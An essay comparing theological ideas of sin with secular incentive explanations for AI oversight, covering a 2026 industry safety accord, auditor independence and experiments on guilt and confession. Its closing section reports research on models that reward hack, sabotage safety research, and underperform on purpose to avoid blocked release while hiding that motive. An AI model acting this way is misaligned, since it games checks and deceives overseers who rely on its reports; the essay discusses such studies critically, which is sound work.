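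The theology's clearest contribution is advice for the people who recommend oversight. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls for qualified assessors, disclosure of conflicts and independent reviews of quality, and Desai's firm sells that kind of assessment. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations that evaluate AI, published a letter urging AI companies to use evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". These interests don't make either proposal wrong, and Desai's article is open about the firm's business. But Niebuhr would have expected reformers to design checks that give people like themselves an important role. A public choice theorist would expect this too, at least where money or influence is involved. The theologian would add that the critic who points this out should look for the same fault in her own proposal.

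### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo XIV's encyclical of May 2026, *Magnifica Humanitas*, gives the most authoritative Catholic case for overseeing AI. It includes all three secular explanations. He writes that systems that seem neutral can reproduce their designers' stereotypes, that every tool embodies choices about what it measures, ignores and optimizes, and that a race for commercial and geopolitical dominance drives development. He asks for clear responsibility at every stage, so that people can find out who must justify a decision and repair any harm. He says appeals to ethics aren't enough without strong laws, "independent oversight", informed users and politicians who do their jobs.

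His most original passage is about alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. He says a more moral AI is not enough if its morality is "determined by a few". People must be able to discuss the ethical frameworks openly and hold them to shared standards of justice. Otherwise those who control AI will impose their own moral vision on everyone else, and it will become part of the systems without anyone noticing.

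Leo objects that very few people write the principles for AI, whereas Stephen Driscoll's objection to written principles was that the people who write them are sinful. If a company invited ten thousand more people to help write its principles, Leo's objection would become much weaker, but Driscoll's would stand because the newcomers would also be sinners. Leo's objection would still apply if the original writers were saints, because he denies that technical power gives anyone the right to govern.

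The encyclical does contain a doctrine of universal temptation. Leo quotes Augustine on the two loves that built two cities, the love of God and the love of self, and says they still compete "in our hearts today". He also writes of an evil in the human heart that ruins society. But his realism about institutions is gentler than Niebuhr's. He cites the Red Cross, the abolition of slavery and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as evidence that people can create laws and practices that limit the abuse of power. He adds that all of them met resistance and narrow interests, and that such progress is often set back.

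Alistair McFadyen's standard suggests removing each idea in turn to see whether the proposals depend on it. Without the passages on the two loves and the evil in the heart, the case for oversight is almost unchanged. The remaining argument is that a few companies control the data and computing power, that they escape public scrutiny, and that the people affected have a dignity that entitles them to take part. Universal sin without dignity or concentrated power would still be a reason to check developers, but it would give little reason to give affected communities a voice, since they are sinners too. The proposals therefore rest on dignity and concentrated power. For Leo that dignity comes from God, but an atheist who believes in equal dignity on other grounds could accept most of the proposals.

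The two arguments can lead to different designs. A city might, for example, use AI to decide who gets housing benefits and appoint a panel of tenants to supervise it. Leo's argument supports having tenants on the panel, and he insists that communities should help set the standards instead of merely monitoring standards that others have set. The universality claim implies that the tenants may favor their own neighborhoods, so the panel should publish its reasons and rejected applicants should be able to appeal.

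Leo applies something like this to one overseer, the Catholic Church. He calls its social teaching an examination of conscience for the Church. He asks the Church to correct secrecy and abuses of power in its own structures, and recommends regularly assessing how its ministers use their authority. Few companies or regulators that write about AI oversight are as frank about themselves.

His biblical images also bear on the problem of overseers who share the same faults. He describes the Tower of Babel as a project with one language, one technology and one direction, and prefers Nehemiah's rebuilding of Jerusalem, in which each family took a section of the wall. Variety is useful for oversight because different people tend to miss different things. But Nehemiah's families divided the work, so no other family's work backed up a weak section. For a dangerous model, it would be better to have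 several different groups inspect the same part.

### The auditors that six companies agreed to hire

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers: internal controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems. In December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire the auditors by December 31, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company will also aim to have its board committee meet by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026),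 in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Under the accord, each company chooses its own auditor and, since the commitment is to "hire" one, presumably pays it. The reform of factory audits in Gujarat stopped plants from choosing and paying their own auditors, and added surprise rechecks. Desai notes that the accord doesn't define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could agree to a narrow scope, or assess controls it had helped to design, and the company would still have kept its promise.

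The board committee is the only one of the four layers that oversees the auditor, and it belongs to the company under audit. It also depends on the other layers for information, so if the internal team and the auditor both miss a fault, the committee will probably never learn of it. The three checkers are therefore less independent than they first appear. The committee is still worth having, mainly because it can make the company act on what the others find. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

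The accord is better than nothing, and even its signatories don't present it as a finished system. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it "a start". The incentive account already explains most of what is missing, and it implies a fairly cheap fix. The six companies could pay into a common fund, and someone outside them could assign their auditors by lot.

The government is the obvious candidate to run the fund. But The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that AI executives and investors were among the largest individual donors in 2025 to a political committee aligned with the president. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife together gave $25 million. Trump has also said he may set up a ten-person board to police AI safety, but he has not named its members. A gift doesn't prove that anyone will be lenient, but it is a reason to have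 someone check the board too.

Nonprofit evaluators have other ties. METR, which tests AI models, says it takes no money from the leading laboratories. But Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's models is married to someone who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR says the appointment came after the investigation ended. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes a wider pattern in which wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. Many of these charities belong to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much of the research on AI safety.

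Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) finds gaps in the Forum's published rules on independence. The rules don't cover pending job offers, for instance, and they can't stop evaluators from worrying that they will lose access next time if they write a harsh report. That worry is an ordinary incentive, and it can affect evaluators who take no fee.

If shared donors and careers lead these evaluators to overlook the same things, hiring three of them would be like having the three checkers with a common cause. Bak-Coleman shows that the ties exist, but not that they cause shared misses. One could test this by planting faults in a model, giving it to several evaluators and counting how often they miss the same ones. Until somebody does, it would be sensible to mix evaluators whose ties differ, such as a charity-funded nonprofit, a commercial assurance firm and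 a rival laboratory. Each has an obvious bias, but from a different source, since the nonprofit depends on donors, the firm on clients and the laboratory on beating its competitor.

Trying to reduce an auditor's ignorance can make her less independent. Krywko reports that in September 2026 Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access like that of the companies' own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, says that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are no more use to them than none. But he also warns that auditors who work in the building and go to the Friday drinks will befriend the staff and find it hard to criticize them. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". A purely financial version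 of the incentive account would leave out this risk, because auditors can lose their independence without being paid anything extra. A company could rotate its auditors, but then it would keep losing the ones who understood its systems best.

### What distrust costs

All this checking could make honest people less honest. Bruno Frey (1997) argued in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* that laws which treat citizens as cheats weaken their willingness to behave well. His evidence included lower tax evasion in Swiss cantons with more direct democracy, though those cantons may differ in other ways. Samuel Bowles (2008) reviewed experiments on this effect in *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine "The Moral Sentiments"*. In one, some day-care centers in Haifa began to fine parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, apparently because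 parents saw the fine as a price, and it stayed high after the fines ended.

In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld (2006) tested the effect of distrust itself. One player, the agent, had 120 points and could give some of them to another player, the principal, who received two points for each one given. Before the agent decided, the principal could impose a minimum or let the agent choose freely. The available minimum differed between groups.

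| Minimum the principal could impose | Average gift when the agent was free | Average gift when the principal imposed the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 17.4 | 25.4 |

A high minimum worked, but a low one insulted the agents without forcing them to give much, and their gifts fell by half. Anthony Ziegelmeyer and colleagues later repeated the low and medium versions four times in *Hidden Costs of Control* (2012). They again found that control had hidden costs, but these were usually too small to outweigh its benefits.

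An example with invented numbers shows when the effect would matter for audits. Suppose that 70 of 100 auditors are conscientious and miss 10% of faults, while the other 30 are careless and miss 60%. Together they miss 25%. New checks halve the careless auditors' rate to 30%, but the conscientious ones resent the checks and put in less effort. If the conscientious auditors then miss 15%, the overall rate falls to 19.5% and the checks are worth having. If they miss more than about 23%, the overall rate is higher than it was before the checks. Tough checks worked well in Gujarat, where auditors were so unreliable under the old system that there was little good conduct to lose.

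Theologians can reply that the doctrine of sin never required designing oversight for knaves alone. In Christian teaching, sin damages a nature that God made good, and Niebuhr rests half of his case for democracy on the human capacity for justice. Leo XIV writes that even in people who do terrible things "a small light continues to shine". This answers the charge that anyone who believes in universal corruption must treat everyone as a cheat. But a regulator can't learn from it how many of her auditors are conscientious, and her decision depends on that number. Hume, who didn't think most people were knaves, would have been just as worried about insulting honest officials.

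The universality claim may be more useful for explaining checks to the people who have to undergo them. Falk and Kosfeld also ran a version in which the experimenters set the minimum, so that it no longer expressed the principal's distrust. Agents gave more than they did when the principal had chosen the same minimum. A check that applies to everyone, including the person who ordered it, doesn't imply distrust of anyone in particular. Leo recommends assessing the Church's ministers in this spirit, to learn and correct mistakes rather than to judge individuals. Christians who call themselves sinners in church every week may find such checks easier to accept. Secular institutions can also get people to accept universal checks. Airline pilots, for example, run through a checklist before every flight, however good their record, and few of them take it as an insult.

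## What the moral framing does

The word "sin" might change how people treat an AI failure once they have found it, even if the idea of sin predicts nothing about developers or auditors that psychology and economics don't, and leads to no new design for oversight. That would be a smaller contribution than explaining or preventing failures, but it may affect whether people admit to future ones.

### Four words for one failure

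When a lender's software rejects creditworthy applicants from poor districts, what people call the failure affects who has to act and when they can stop.

| If people call it | Who has to act | What they do | When they have finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bug | The engineers | Fix the software | When it scores applicants correctly |
| An injustice | The lender or a court | Compensate the rejected applicants | When the applicants have what the lender owed them |
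| A bad incentive | Managers or a regulator | Change what earns staff a bonus | When careful lending pays |
| A sin | The people who did wrong | Confess, repent, make amends and ask forgiveness | When they are at peace with God and, if possible, with the applicants |

The lender could complete the first three without anyone admitting wrongdoing. A manager who saw the figures and buried them could leave for another firm with a clean record. The manager could also confess and feel forgiven while the software goes on rejecting people, which Christian teaching condemns. In Luke's Gospel, the tax collector Zacchaeus promises to repay four times what he took from anyone he cheated, and in Matthew's Gospel, Jesus tells worshipers to make peace with a person they have wronged before they bring their gift to the altar. A Christian who calls the failure sin therefore still has to get the software fixed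 and the applicants compensated.

Secular institutions have their own ways of getting people to own up. Many engineering teams hold "blameless" reviews after an outage, so that people can explain their mistakes without fear of punishment. Competition authorities often let off the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess. A confessional also makes it safe to admit things, but the penitent accepts fault and hopes for pardon, whereas a blameless review assigns no fault. That makes the review a poor fit for the manager who buried the figures, because he is at fault. The cartel deal suits him better, though it requires only that he give information, not that he be sorry. The nearest secular equivalent to confession is probably restorative justice, in which mediators bring offenders together with the people they harmed.

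### Is ethics too narrow?

Some Christian writers think the secular responses leave out something essential. In *Sin and Grace*, the last chapter of *AI, Faith, and the Future*, Baker (2022) grants that ethical analysis of AI is useful and necessary but argues that it is not enough. He thinks its ideas about dignity and morality will remain reductive unless they are based on an understanding of human beings as "persons-in-communion".

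This is a fair complaint about checklist ethics. A lender can pass every item on the list and still treat a whole neighborhood as a risk to manage. But care ethicists also start from relationships and dependence, and many of them are secular. Compared with their work, Baker mainly adds grace, meaning unearned help and pardon that people can't supply for themselves. A secular ethicist can tell the manager to apologize, but has no pardon to offer if the applicants refuse to forgive him.

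In her University of Washington doctoral dissertation, *Righteous AI*, Huizinga (2022) asked whether a Christian worldview has anything unique to contribute to AI ethics. She interviewed 21 Christians who worked in technology, AI or ethics for about an hour each. She started with founding members of AI and Faith, an organization whose board she sits on, and found others through referrals.

Huizinga originally planned to ask about trade-offs, such as using people's data to improve a service while respecting their privacy. Several informants ignored these questions or objected to them. One, whom she calls Benedict, said that a company can do both if it encrypts the data properly, but that a startup will choose a cheaper solution. Huizinga came to think that many supposed dilemmas were cases where people knew the right thing to do and didn't want to do it, and she quotes the Letter of James,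 which calls this sin.

The word "sin" is useful here because "trade-off" suggests that a reasonable person could choose either way. An engineer who has to ask herself "do I know what is right and not want to do it?" may find that she does. But Benedict's own explanation was money, which the incentive account already covers, and a blunt secular colleague could ask her the same question.

Other informants made more theological points. A professor of computer science and theology said that tools amplify human sinfulness along with human abilities. A machine learning researcher said that ethics does not easily capture the mercy and grace of God. Huizinga concluded that secular thinkers try to make people good without a transcendent reason or power, while Christians look to God for both.

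All 21 informants were Christians, so the interviews can show what Christians think they contribute, but not whether that contribution is unique. To find that out, the researcher would have needed to ask their secular colleagues the same questions. She also didn't check whether her informants built anything differently. She began from the view that humanistic principles are insufficient, and she did not intend the findings to generalize.

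*A Christian Ethic for AI?* (Smeltzer, 2022), an undergraduate thesis at Baylor University, compares two official church documents. One is a 2019 statement of twelve articles from the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States. The other is the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life helped to write. They differ in breadth, practicality, audience, authority and purpose. The Baptist statement was written for evangelicals and cites only the Bible. Because the Rome Call was meant to win agreement from everyone in the field, it cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and avoids open theology.

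Smeltzer also found that both documents treat technology as a good, call for protecting vulnerable people, hold that humans are superior to machines, affirm equal dignity and rights, and put human welfare at the center. She concludes that these limits on AI are distinctly Christian but not exclusively so, since people of other faiths or none can accept them. Two documents are a small sample of Christian thought, but sin is not among their five shared points. The Baptists do mention using data for "sinful purposes". When these two churches set out what they wanted from AI, their common ground was human dignity, which was also the basis for most of Leo XIV's proposals on oversight.

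### If everyone is guilty

The political theorist Hannah Arendt warned against confessing guilt collectively. "Where all are guilty, no one is," she wrote in *On Violence* (1970), adding that such confessions protect the actual culprits from discovery. She thought that guilt belongs to particular people for particular acts, and that citizens can share political responsibility for what their country did without being guilty of it.

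The software may reflect the prejudice in all of us, but if the lender's chief executive announced this, it would draw attention away from the manager who hid the figures.

Christians have two good replies. First, Reinhold Niebuhr's distinction between equal sin and unequal guilt lets a believer say that everyone is a sinner and that this manager did most of the harm. Second, although worshipers recite general confessions together, Catholics who confess to a priest must name their own grave sins one by one and can't just say "we are all fallen." However, neither reply stops anyone from using the doctrine in the way Arendt feared. A journalist could test any public confession by an AI company by looking for a decision, its date and the name of the person who made it.

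Blaming human nature can also excuse a whole firm. If all lenders employ sinners, sin can't explain why one lender's software did harm and a competitor's didn't. A regulator needs to find what differs between the two firms, perhaps a bonus scheme or a skipped test. Theologians can accept this, because the doctrine of sin was never meant to replace an investigation, but then they can't offer sin as the explanation of that particular failure.

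A related worry is that people who think corruption is everywhere will give up fighting it. History has examples on both sides. When William Wilberforce told the British Parliament in 1789 that "we are all guilty" of the slave trade, he was trying to persuade it to abolish the trade. Arendt might have answered that he was really talking about political responsibility, since Parliament had the power to act.

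Some experimental evidence supports the worry. In *The Curse of Good Intentions*, Cheeseman and Peiffer (2021) had 1,200 people in Lagos, Nigeria, play a game for real money. Each player started with $5 and was told that a stranger elsewhere in the city also had $5. A player who paid a bribe of $1.50 would take the stranger's money and leave with $8.50. Before the game, most players read one of five short messages about corruption, and a control group read none.

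In the control group, 41% paid the bribe, compared with 48% of those who had read a message. The message about religious leaders condemning corruption raised bribery by about 10 percentage points, though the evidence for that figure is fairly weak (p < 0.10). According to a summary by U4, an anti-corruption research center, three of the five messages encouraged bribery. They backfired mainly among people who already believed that corruption was widespread. One message, which described corruption as theft of ordinary people's taxes, did reduce bribery among the less pessimistic.

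Cheeseman and Peiffer think the anti-corruption messages reminded pessimists that everyone else was paying bribes, so refusing seemed pointless. None of the messages taught original sin, and a short paragraph from a researcher is not much like years of churchgoing. But someone who tells engineers only that corruption is universal also risks making resistance seem pointless. She would probably do better to tell them whom it harms.

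### Pride and the people with little power

Niebuhr's usual diagnosis was pride, and in 1960 the theologian Valerie Saiving argued that it fitted men better than women. In *The Human Situation: A Feminine View* she wrote that theologians such as Niebuhr had described the temptations of people with power and a strong sense of self, then prescribed selflessness for everyone. Many women of her time had the opposite problem, because they gave themselves away so completely in serving others that they had little self left.

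Some people at AI companies are in a similar position, whatever their sex. A contractor paid hourly to test models, for example, might notice something odd in one of them and say nothing because she assumes the senior staff know better. Telling her to be humble would strengthen the habit that kept her quiet, though the same advice might help the head of the laboratory.

Theologians can answer by widening the diagnosis to include omissions, which also count as sins. Missio Dei's *AI May Encourage Sin*, for example, focuses mainly on acedia, or spiritual sloth, which it says AI encourages. On this view, the contractor's fault, if she has one, is failing to speak.

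This answers Saiving's objection, but it makes "sin" less useful as a guide. If asserting oneself too much and asserting oneself too little are both sins, people who are called sinners can't tell which way to change until someone looks at how much power each of them has. It may also be wrong to blame the contractor at all. If her agency drops people who make trouble, asking her to repent would be cruel, and the decent response is to protect her job.

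### Engineers who don't believe in God

Many people who build AI don't believe in God, so they would not accept that anyone has a broken relation with him. Huizinga cites a 2018 Lincoln Network survey in which about half of technology workers called themselves atheist or agnostic. She also cites a Pew Research Center study that found 84% of the world's population identified with a religion, so AI's users may find the language of sin more natural than its makers do.

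One answer is to translate "sin" into secular terms. The Rome Call does this, and so did Chris Olah, an atheist, when he named pride among the pressures on AI companies at the Vatican. An unbeliever can also confess to colleagues, change her ways and ask the people she hurt to forgive her. But a secular translation can't offer her forgiveness from God, which for Christians is the purpose of repentance. McFadyen warned theologians against adding God to a secular account as an ornament, and a translated "sin" leaves God out entirely.

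A company could let its staff choose how to reflect on a failure. Believers could pray about it while others discuss it, and the company could require the same written account from everyone.

### Confession, guilt and later conduct

Whether moral framing affects conduct is partly an empirical question, and psychologists have studied one part of it, promises made in advance. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty* (2025) describes an experiment in which 21,506 people in Britain and the United States played an online game where they could cheat on their taxes for real money. Researchers tested 21 oaths against no oath. Ten raised compliance significantly, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The preprint, *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, adds that the best oath nearly halved evasion, and that neither experts nor laypeople correctly predicted which oaths would work best.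 So moral words can make people more honest, but a company that writes its own pledge should test it before relying on it.

Research on remembered wrongdoing comes closer to confession. *Atoning Past Indulgences* reviews earlier studies in which people who recalled doing something immoral were more likely to help an experimenter, gave more time or money to charity, and cheated less on a later test. Ding, Xie and colleagues (2016), in *Why Does the “Sinner” Act Prosocially?*, propose that guilt links the old wrong to the new good deed, especially in people who care a lot about being moral. *A Theory of Guilt Appeals* describes guilt as involving a sense of personal responsibility for harm, and covers both appeals to guilt that work and those that backfire.

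These people thought about their own acts, whereas the players in Lagos read about corruption in general. The two kinds of study differ in too many ways for a proper comparison, but together they suggest that asking an engineer what she did would probably work better than telling her what everyone is like.

Guilt doesn't always help the person who was harmed, either. In some of the experiments, people made up for a wrong by helping somebody else, and in others they punished themselves, for instance by holding their arms in painfully cold water for longer. The lender's manager might give generously to charity and never contact the applicants.

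*Can the Wounds of War be Healed?* (Cilliers, Dube and Siddiqi, 2015) reports a large randomized trial of public confession in Sierra Leone, after a civil war in which neighbors had often fought one another. A local charity held two-day bonfire ceremonies where victims described what they had suffered and perpetrators asked for forgiveness. Nobody was paid or prosecuted for taking part. The researchers chose at random which areas got the program and surveyed 200 villages.

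J-PAL's *Community Reconciliation in Sierra Leone* reports that people in villages with the program forgave perpetrators more, trusted former fighters 22% more, and gave more to shared facilities such as clinics. Their views about how culpable the fighters were did not change significantly, which counts against the fear that forgiving people means forgetting what they did. But the program also damaged mental health. Signs of post-traumatic stress appeared in 11% of people, compared with 8% elsewhere, and depression rose by 47%. Both the good and bad effects lasted nearly three years.

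The trial can't isolate the effect of confession, because the program also included months of preparation and follow-up, and it did not track whether those who confessed behaved better afterwards. Being refused a loan is also very different from surviving a massacre. Even so, a company that wants to confess in public would be wise to ask the people it harmed whether they want to be there.

### Telling a model that cheating is fine

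With AI models, researchers can change the moral description of an act and keep nearly everything else the same. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models that had learned to reward hack by passing coding tests without solving the problems. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes that study and repeats its main result. Learning to cheat made the models misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research, an effect called emergent misalignment. The most reliable remedy, called inoculation prompting, was a line added to the training prompt telling the model that cheating was acceptable there. The models still cheated, but the cheating no longer led to other misconduct.

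Jose and Stastny trained a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that it could pass only by cheating. Models that learned to cheat without the extra line became more misaligned on an average of ten measures, while those that learned with it scored about the same as models that had never cheated. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

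In Romans, Paul suggests that condemning an act can make the sinner worse, because the commandment against coveting stirs up the desire to covet. The experiment is only an analogy to this and doesn't test theology. The likely explanation for the models' behavior is that a model associates cheating with other bad conduct, much as it associates bad advice with a reckless speaker, unless the prompt breaks the link. If only persons can sin, these models did not sin in any of the versions. The extra line also gave permission, which is different from forgiveness, since people forgive an act afterwards, because it was wrong. An employer who told engineers in advance that they could fake test results would expect many fake results.

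The effect is also less robust than it first looked. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on examples of bad behavior, using prompts that excused the behavior. Like mixing in harmless data, this hid the misconduct but did not remove it. The misconduct returned when a prompt resembled the excuse, even if the prompt meant the opposite. Training on the model's own answers, or including its reasoning, reduced the problem but did not end it. Those conditions are closer to how Anthropic trains its models, so the problem may be smaller in those models.

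Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the excuse as a belief. Before the training that taught the model to cheat, they gave it about 56,000 invented documents presenting reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. The model adopted the idea, defended it in debate and judged its own cheating less harshly. After it had learned to cheat, though, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, against 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. The model's stated views on cheating were a poor predictor of how learning to cheat would affect it.

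That is a warning for anyone who hopes to make models behave by giving them something like a religion. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (Habdank, 2026) proposes training a model on "Simulation Theology", in which the world is a simulation and an unseen observer keeps it running for the sake of humanity. Nobody has yet trained a model on this worldview, and the paper reports no experimental results.

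OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) tests an idea borrowed from the confessional. A model gives its answer and then writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards the report only for honesty, and nothing in it lowers the reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke its instructions without confessing in an average of only 4.4% of cases. Most of these failures to confess occurred because the model failed to recognize that it had done anything wrong.

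A model's confession only partly resembles a church confession. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare the method to a tip line on which the model turns itself in and still keeps the reward for its misconduct. A priest would expect a thief to return the money and intend to stop stealing, but the model isn't asked to do either. OpenAI says that confessions reveal bad behavior but don't prevent it. The reports can also leave out motives. In one test, the model had a reason to do badly on purpose, because a high score would supposedly stop its release. It sometimes admitted to giving wrong answers without giving that reason.
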